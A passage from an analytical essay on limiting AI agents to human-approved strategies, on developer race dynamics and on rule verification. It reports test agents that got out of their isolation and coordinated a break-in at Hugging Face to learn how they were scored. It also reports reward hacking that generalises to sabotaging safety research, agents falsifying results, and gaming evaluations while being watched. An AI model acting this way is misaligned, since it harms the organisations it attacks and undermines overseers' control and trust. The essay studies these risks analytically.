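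Any programmer who read the code would have recognised the trick, so this was again a failure to look, or rather a decision by the researchers not to penalise something they knew about. The study suggests that rewarding one bad strategy can do much more harm than the strategy itself. A few faked tests are far less serious than a model that sabotages safety research. This makes the loss L in the earlier break-even calculation larger than it looks, which favours the ceiling.

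But the researchers also found a much easier remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. Whether the model learns to treat the cheating as a violation apparently matters a good deal. Developers who can prevent the other misconduct this way have less reason to give up measured rewards, at least where they have anticipated the cheating.

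### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They took part although they recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment. They also believed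 that the scoring included a check on their methods, but OpenAI had apparently never put one in place.

The attack is only weak support for the ceiling, although the ceiling is meant to prevent long plans that machines carry out to satisfy a measurement. People could easily have recognised this plan as bad. The agents wrote in English about cheating, and any engineer who had read their messages at the time would have known what was wrong. Nobody seems to have observed the behaviour, which is a reason for stronger isolation and better monitoring. The agents were also being tested at the time, whereas the ceiling works by changing what training rewards. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, so it does not establish whether approval-based training would have prevented the attack.

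Defenders of the ceiling can point to two details. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications, so monitors may not always see what an agent did. The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, far too many to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. People could understand any one message but not necessarily keep up with all of them. With enough agents, a plan can involve too many messages for people to judge, even if every part of it is simple.

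Raters who cannot read a thousand transcripts after an incident could not have approved every step in them beforehand either, so they would have had to rely on a reward model.

None of the four cases involved behaviour that people could see in full but not recognise as bad. This is weaker evidence against the ceiling than it seems, because people don't file incident reports about harms they can't recognise, so we can't tell whether such harms are rare or just go unnoticed. The cases do show that good scores can hide bad behaviour, often for a long time.

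### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex London defends using systems that nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. Lithium has helped people with bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about why.

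London also thinks that explanations deserve less trust than they get. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, and doctors have used them to justify treatments that did not help. He argues that when knowledge of causes is this shaky, showing that a treatment or diagnostic system works matters more than explaining how it works. The heart drugs of the 1980s are a good example, since a trial found that they were harmful despite a good explanation of why they should help.

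This is a strong argument, but it defends treatments that people can check even though they can't explain them. It depends on conditions that hold fairly well for a pill and less well for many agents.

A treatment has to go through trials that test for harms. Developers can put an agent through trials too, and for a system that reads X-rays this works much as it does for a drug. Rare harms are hard to detect in both cases. If n independent cases produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious injuries rules out a rate above about one in 1,000, but not a rate of one in 10,000.

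For the invented strategies C and E, the break-even share of harmful strategies was 3.3 per cent, so about 90 tested strategies without any harm would be enough to justify removing the ceiling. Where an irreversible harm also forfeited later gains, the break-even share was 0.8 per cent, and about 390 harmless strategies would be needed. Testing that many is manageable, provided that the testers would notice every harm, including the slow ones. For the antibiotic rules, noticing every harm would take ten years.

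Trials are also informative only if researchers publish the failures, just as a medical regulator could not judge a drug if it saw only the patients who recovered. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or about 9 per cent. According to Infobae, Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model could not solve.

London's argument also depends on the setting staying the same after the trial. The human body changes slowly, and lithium works the same way whether or not anyone is observing. Developers update agents every few months, and opponents adapt to them, as they did to KataGo. The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days reasoning about how OpenAI would score them. An agent that can tell when it is on trial may behave well during the trial, in which case the results are weak evidence of what it will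 do later.

Finally, people must be able to limit the harm from a mistake once they find it. A doctor can stop a drug that makes a patient worse, and although some patients suffer permanent harm, a trial confines it to the people who took part. How much people can limit the harm from an agent's mistake varies greatly. A hospital can switch off a program that misreads scans and have doctors look at the scans again, but switching off a program that overprescribes antibiotics won't remove the resistant bacteria it has helped to spread.

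Many narrow AI systems meet these standards, and London is right that banning them for lack of an explanation would be foolish. Agents that pursue long plans in a changing world mostly do not meet them. London's standard would have caught the pneumonia model's error only with the right kind of trial. The model would have passed a check against old records, whereas a trial that sent real patients home would have exposed the error through the deaths of some of them. Reading the model exposed the error more cheaply and without harming any patients.

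### The harm of holding good strategies back

Doctors still don't fully understand how lithium works, so if they had insisted on an explanation before prescribing it, patients would still be waiting. Suppose an unexplained treatment would save 100 lives a year, a proper trial takes three years, and working out the mechanism takes ten. 300 people would die during the wait for the trial, and 1,000 during the wait for the mechanism. The longer wait would mean 700 more deaths, and its only benefit would be whatever protection the explanation adds to a good trial. Those deaths matter as much as deaths from a harmful treatment, although nobody will ever identify the patients.

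The ceiling requires only that raters expect a strategy to work, not that anyone can explain it. Raters can expect lithium to work because trials have tested the same treatment on other patients. An agent's past successes, however, came from different strategies, so they provide little evidence about whether its latest proposal has a hidden flaw.

A developer can recover some of the value lost by limiting an agent to recognisable strategies if it tests an unrecognised strategy in isolation, watches for side effects, and then lets raters approve it. This takes time and works only for strategies that people can repeat, such as a vaccine design. It wouldn't work for a plan to merge two particular companies, because that situation will arise only once.

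### Who answers for the result

When a strategy goes wrong, the people it harmed will want to know whether anyone could have prevented it. A doctor whose patient reacts badly to lithium can point to the trials and to the dose she chose, but if an AI agent's antibiotic rules led to a resistant infection, the hospital could point only to the agent's earlier success. Investigators could not easily tell whether the developer had been careless or unlucky, because even a careful developer could not have understood the strategy well enough to foresee much.

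People need to know why a failure happened, both to assign blame and to prevent the next one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of agents working against their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

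In the Hugging Face investigation, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They could reconstruct the agents' motives only because the agents had reasoned in words. If the agents had reasoned in some more efficient form, as Silver and Sutton hope agents will, the investigators might have established what the agents did but not why.

Training on approval leaves a better record. For each kind of action that was rewarded, a developer can find the raters' judgements and ask why they approved of it. But a record of many approvals can also leave nobody responsible, or lead people to blame the wrong person. A contractor who approved one harmless-looking step out of thousands is hardly to blame for the overall result.

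Choosing to keep results secret makes all of this worse. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, but withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee reasonably wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, but until then outsiders can't check it or learn from it.

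### What people do not learn

Mathematicians value a proof partly for the ideas in it, which they can use on other problems. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports the complaint that mathematicians may be unable to build on OpenAI's results because they do not know how the model arrived at them. OpenAI supplied summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

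The complaint is probably too pessimistic about the best results. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function and that somebody has already followed it up. They also describe its method, a way of making two existing techniques compatible, in terms that a specialist could use. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding major results produced by AI. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas once researchers extracted and taught them, and mathematicians will no doubt do the same with proofs they care about. But this takes effort from experts, and a model can produce results much faster than they can study them.

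The supply of experts may also suffer. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that experts expect the upheaval to affect graduate students most. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, suggested that the release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career researchers. He added that some now fear they contributed to the results by using AI tools, and may talk less openly about their work.

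Raters develop their judgement by spending years working on problems themselves, including many that a machine could now solve for them. It is too early to say how many students will leave the field, but if fewer people do this work, fewer will be able to recognise a good strategy. Agents limited to strategies that raters recognise will then be more restricted, even as their abilities improve.

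## Competition between developers

A developer that stops limiting its agents to strategies human raters can recognise keeps much of what it gains, while most of any harm may fall on other people. It can therefore have good reason to train its agents on measured results even if doing so leaves society as a whole worse off.

### The developer's own break-even point

The break-even share p* = g/(g + L) counts every gain and loss equally, no matter who receives it. A developer that considers only its own interests would change the sum in two ways. It would add m, the market gain from leading its rivals, such as customers who switch to its product. It would also count only the share s of the harm that it bears itself, through lost sales, lawsuits or damage to its own systems. Its expected gain from lifting the ceiling is then

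(1 − p)·(g + m) − p·s·L

so it lifts the ceiling whenever the harmful share p is below

(g + m) / (g + m + s·L)

For the invented strategies C and E, g is 2 and L is 58. Suppose also leading the market is worth 8 and the developer bears a quarter of the harm.

| What the developer counts | Calculation | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and harms to everyone | 2 / (2 + 58) | 3.3% |
| A quarter of the harm | 2 / (2 + 14.5) | 12% |
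| All the harm, plus the market gain | 10 / (10 + 58) | 15% |
| A quarter of the harm, plus the market gain | 10 / (10 + 14.5) | 41% |

If one selected strategy in five is harmful, this developer gains 5.1 on average from lifting the ceiling, and society loses 10. The figure for society excludes the market gain because the developer takes those customers from its competitors.

All these values are invented, and the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the developer captures all of g, although users usually keep much of the benefit of a good product. The second is that a harmful strategy brings no market gain. This is doubtful, because E has the highest measured score and a product that used it might sell very well until the harm was discovered. If the developer keeps the market gain either way, the break-even share becomes (g + m)/(g + s·L), or 61 per cent.

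Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would help, but it would lower this developer's threshold only to 15 per cent, as the table shows. Lowering it to 3.3 per cent would take a penalty of five times the harm, because the market gain makes a good strategy worth five times as much to the developer as to society. Courts can impose such a penalty only if somebody discovers the harm and traces it to the agent. For harm that nobody recognises, s is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 per cent. The ceiling is meant to prevent this kind of harm and would do the most good here, but developers also have the least self-interested reason to keep it in these cases.

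### When a rival moves first

Market gains also put pressure on developers that would prefer to be careful. Suppose two developers face the same numbers as before, with a harmful share of 20 per cent. The table shows the average result for one of them, excluding harm from its rival's agent, which it cannot affect.

| | Rival keeps the ceiling | Rival lifts the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the ceiling | 0 | −6.4 |
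| Developer lifts the ceiling | +5.1 | −1.3 |

If only the rival lifts the ceiling, it has an 80 per cent chance of finding a good strategy, which takes 8 from the other developer, an average loss of 6.4. If both lift it, neither can expect to lead, and each gains an average of 1.6 from good strategies but loses 2.9 from harmful ones, a net loss of 1.3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by lifting the ceiling whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both kept it.

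An enforceable agreement between the two developers would solve the problem here, but not for every harmful share. Below about 12 per cent, both would profit from lifting the ceiling together, counting only the harm their own agents do to them. Society would still lose at any share above 3.3 per cent. Between 3.3 and about 12 per cent, then, the developers have little reason to agree to keep the ceiling, and somebody else would have to press for it.

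### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar problem, in which any number of competitors race to build the first powerful AI system.

- Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins the race.
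- The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, runs from 0 to 1.

Skill decides the race when μ is large, but skimping on safety can decide it when μ is small. A disaster gives every team the worst possible payoff, so no team can leave others to bear the harm, as the developer in the break-even formula can. Teams still take risks, because a team that is too careful lets a rival win.

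Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, since the project might fail whoever runs it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

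(safety level)·e/μ = 1/n, so safety level = μ/(e·n)

The safety level cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions once μ reaches e·n. Below that point, the race becomes more dangerous as either the number of rivals or the enmity between them increases.

Information makes it more dangerous too. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
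|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is that lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 therefore runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

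More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

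If the precaution is keeping the ceiling, the most useful result is that the risk falls in all three cases as μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) rises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. Better help for raters could have this effect, because a developer whose raters can recognise nearly all the good strategies gives up less by keeping the ceiling.

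The exact percentages mean little because the model has one race, one winner and one decision per team. Real developers release new models every few months, watch their rivals and deal with customers and governments. The result about information still counts against the hope that openness will calm the race, since developers publish test scores with almost every release. But the paper acknowledges that teams that hide their capabilities find it harder to build the trust they need for an agreement.

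### Evidence of strong pressure

Developers have moved heavily towards training on measured results, especially in mathematics and programming, where the gains are large. This is not strong evidence of harmful competition, because a programmatic check of a maths answer covers nearly everything that matters, and a careful developer with no rivals would probably use it too. Developers also broke no industry-wide agreement, because none existed. Long tasks that are hard to check, such as running a business or directing research, will be a better test of whether competition is harmful, because a developer could reward profits or citations instead of a rater's judgement of each step.

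Investors are already paying for agents that would learn without any human judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that Silver became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. Within about three months the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. That was Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major round of investment), according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the company's law firm.

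In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why the venture capital firm Sequoia co-led Ineffable's funding round. Ineffable's agents are to start with no human data and learn only from the consequences of their actions. Huang and Lin hope the agents will develop "non-human strategies" for problems that people do not yet know how to solve. These strategies are what attract the investors, but limiting agents to strategies that human raters can recognise would exclude many of them.

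The other investors include the chip maker Nvidia and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, as SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) reports. Google invested as well, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised it on the deal. Google DeepMind developed MONA, so the same group is paying both for research on limiting agents to recognisable strategies and for a company that intends to go beyond them. This is consistent for an investor who is unsure which approach will win, and it suggests that Google would not want to be left out if agents trained on results turned out to be much better.

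Huang and Lin call the investment "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline uncertain, so the investment does not show that Ineffable's approach works or that other developers will have to copy it. But with $1.1 billion, Ineffable can try the approach whether or not the established laboratories are willing to.

Anthropic's change of policy is more direct evidence of competitive pressure. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition closely resembles the race model's result for public capabilities, where the leader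 takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The change also shows that even a company that takes safety seriously may abandon a promise if it expects its rivals to carry on.

### Evidence that developers can resist

Later in 2026, developers slowed down several times. OpenAI described two delays in *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other use of tools by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

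Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions must have cost money, so competition does not force developers to take every risk. But they came after agents had broken into or probed other organisations' systems and outsiders had noticed. The developers were facing investigations and public criticism, so s in the formula had risen. A pause in response to a visible failure is therefore poor evidence that a developer would accept a permanent loss of performance to prevent failures that nobody can see. A pause of a few weeks also costs much less than a limit on every agent the company trains.

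OpenAI says it has long hidden a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, from the automated graders that help set its reward. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked good, a model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else. Hiding the reasoning from graders preserves it as evidence for people who monitor the model, though it may reduce performance.

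The practice does not determine where the reward comes from, since a grader that never sees the reasoning could still score an action by its results. It also complicates approval, because a rater judging an action in advance would often like to know the agent's reasons. A developer could let the agent write a separate explanation for the rater and keep its private reasoning out of the reward. Training would then push the agent to write persuasive explanations, but its private reasoning might remain useful for checking them.

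Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for wider restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.

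On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

These pauses, practices, proposals and agreements affect when developers train and release models, who examines the models, and which text graders can read. None of them commits anyone to preference-based reward, so a company could comply with all of them while training its agents entirely on profits. They do show that rivals can publicly agree on something within a few weeks when they are worried enough, which an agreement about rewards would also require.

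### Would laboratories adopt the method on their own?

In February 2025, soon after Farquhar and colleagues published MONA, several safety researchers debated whether laboratories would eventually use it without pressure to do so. The discussion began under a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety.

Fabien Roger doubted, with low confidence, that more safety research of this kind would change much. He argued that laboratories would find and use approval-based training anyway if it made models more useful, and that otherwise the evidence of risk would be too weak to persuade them. He thought shortening optimisation horizons was such an obvious remedy that developers would do it themselves if long horizons caused problems in their agents.

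In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah objected that developers might not recognise the cause of software failures. For example, a coding agent might learn from ordinary training to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Developers would penalise this if they knew about it, but they would notice only that the finished software sometimes fails, and they would attribute this to the difficulty of anticipating everything. If they trained another agent with MONA, they might find that its code failed less often, even though they had never seen what was wrong with the first agent. But they would have no particular reason to try MONA, because fixing each failure separately would look cheaper.

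Shah also worried that a laboratory trying MONA for the first time when it is already in trouble would probably get a bad agent, because it wouldn't have learned how to produce good approval. People could then easily conclude that the method doesn't work. He considered how to produce good approval by far the biggest open question, though he thought developers could use MONA in production almost immediately.

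Roger found this story plausible, and thought it would become much more plausible once failures caused by long horizons appeared in real products. He suggested that laboratories could disclose enough about their training techniques for outsiders to spot such failures. Shah was doubtful, because the disclosures would have to be drastic and would conflict with security and commercial secrecy unless only a very small group saw them.

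The two still disagreed about priorities. Roger expected that the systems laboratories would use to speed up safety research would not have invisible long-horizon problems. He preferred that laboratories give up performance for other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. He said he would change his advice if MONA reduced performance very little, or if there were decent evidence that it prevented invisible failures with catastrophic consequences. Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part, agreed that MONA would obviously prevent hacks that take several steps, but did not expect it to perform well enough to be worth part of the safety budget.

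In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked why companies hadn't already adopted approval-based training if it worked for agents that use computers. Shah declined to speculate about companies in public, but said that no leading laboratory was so competent that he could not suggest improvements. He also gave a simpler reason, that agents did not yet do much serious reward hacking.

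That reason has weakened since early 2025. Agents have done serious damage during long tasks, and developers have mainly announced pauses and stronger safeguards in response. This seems to fit Shah's prediction that developers would treat failures one at a time better than Roger's that they would shorten the horizon. The evidence is inconclusive, because nobody has shown that long horizons in training caused the incidents, and laboratories publish so little about their training that one could have shortened its horizons without telling anyone.

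Shah is also fairly hopeful that developers will have time to react. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he said he expected people to see problems coming and to be able to work on many of them in advance, though with some added risk at the point when AI systems become powerful enough to take over. This is compatible with what he told Roger, because developers may see clearly that their agents misbehave without connecting the misbehaviour to their training methods.

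### Designs that are good enough

Sebastian Farquhar, the lead author of the MONA paper, hopes that competition need not favour the most powerful design available, though he calls this a gamble. In his post with colleagues, he imagines a coalition of people who support "a satisficing design", one that is good enough for their purposes, over one that maximises performance. He expects people to join only if they are confident that they can still get the good things they want from AI.

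The coalition could be useful without including everyone. If the largest developers, cloud providers and customers joined, an outsider would find it harder to turn a better measured score into a market lead, so m would be smaller. But the longer the members kept the ceiling, the more an outsider that did not need their business or services would gain by abandoning it.

Customers may also prefer an agent whose work they can check. Organisations already make capable staff get approval for spending, write down their reasons and submit to audits, although this slows them down. The comparison with agents is imperfect, since few managers approve every step an employee takes, and most judge employees at least partly by results. Still, a bank that must justify its loan decisions to a regulator, or a hospital that must defend its treatment rules in court, might pay more for an agent that takes only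 steps its staff can recognise as sensible.

Suppose a developer that keeps the ceiling earns a premium v from such customers. It would lose the premium by lifting the ceiling, whether the strategy that training then selected was good or harmful. Its threshold falls to

(g + m − v) / (g + m + s·L)

With the earlier numbers, a premium of 6 lowers the threshold from 41 to about 16 per cent. Customer demand can therefore help a good deal, but it isn't enough to lower the threshold to society's 3.3 per cent, because that would take a premium of about 9.2, which is more than the whole market gain from leading.

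Customer pressure also works only for the things customers care about. A bank may be happy with an agent that treats the bank well and its borrowers badly. A customer who wants readable reasons can get them from an agent that learned its strategy from results, if another model writes the explanation afterwards. Customers can't reward a developer for limiting its agent to strategies raters can recognise unless they know how the developer trained it, and they usually don't.

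### What a rule could verify

A government or an industry body could require developers to keep limiting certain agents, such as those that act for weeks without supervision, to strategies human raters can recognise. Such a rule would be hard to enforce from outside. An inspector cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether its reward came from a rater's judgement or from a measured result, because both can teach the same habits. The inspector cannot tell from the trained network's weights either.

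An inspector inside the company could see much more, because the training software records which rewards the agent received and how many later steps counted towards each action's score. If the records are genuine and complete, an engineer might need only an afternoon to check whether an agent was trained with a horizon of one step. Embedded evaluators, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could do this if their terms gave them access to the records. ANI's report of the promise does not mention rewards.

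It is much harder to verify that advance approval is genuine. A developer could train a model to predict profits and call its predictions approval. The model would score every action before the result was known, as the rule required, but it would favour whatever had raised profits in the past, whether or not a person could see why. An inspector would have to find out what data the approval model was trained on, as well as when it gave its scores.

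A developer could also get round the rule by training one agent on measured results, recording what it did, and training a second agent to imitate the recordings. The second agent could learn the same unrecognisable strategies without ever receiving a reward based on results. A useful rule would therefore have to cover every model whose behaviour an agent learned to copy, including models from other companies and countries.

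Inspectors could partly avoid these problems by testing the judgements directly. They could pick rewarded steps at random, show them to independent raters who do not know the results, and see whether those raters also think the steps are good. If many highly rewarded steps look pointless to competent raters, the reward probably came from something other than raters' judgements. If 300 random steps produce no such case, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of a training run of a billion steps is ten million steps, and the ones that matter might be among them. Raters also disagree in good faith, so a rule would need to allow some mismatches, and a developer could exploit that allowance.

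Inspectors could report only whether a developer had followed the rule when training its agent, and keep its test scores, methods and plans confidential. That confidentiality matters if knowing each other's capabilities can lead rivals to take more risks, as the race model suggests. The reports would give rivals some assurance that they were not the only ones giving up performance. However, rivals would have to trust the inspectors, and a developer in a country that did not admit them could still train on whatever it liked.
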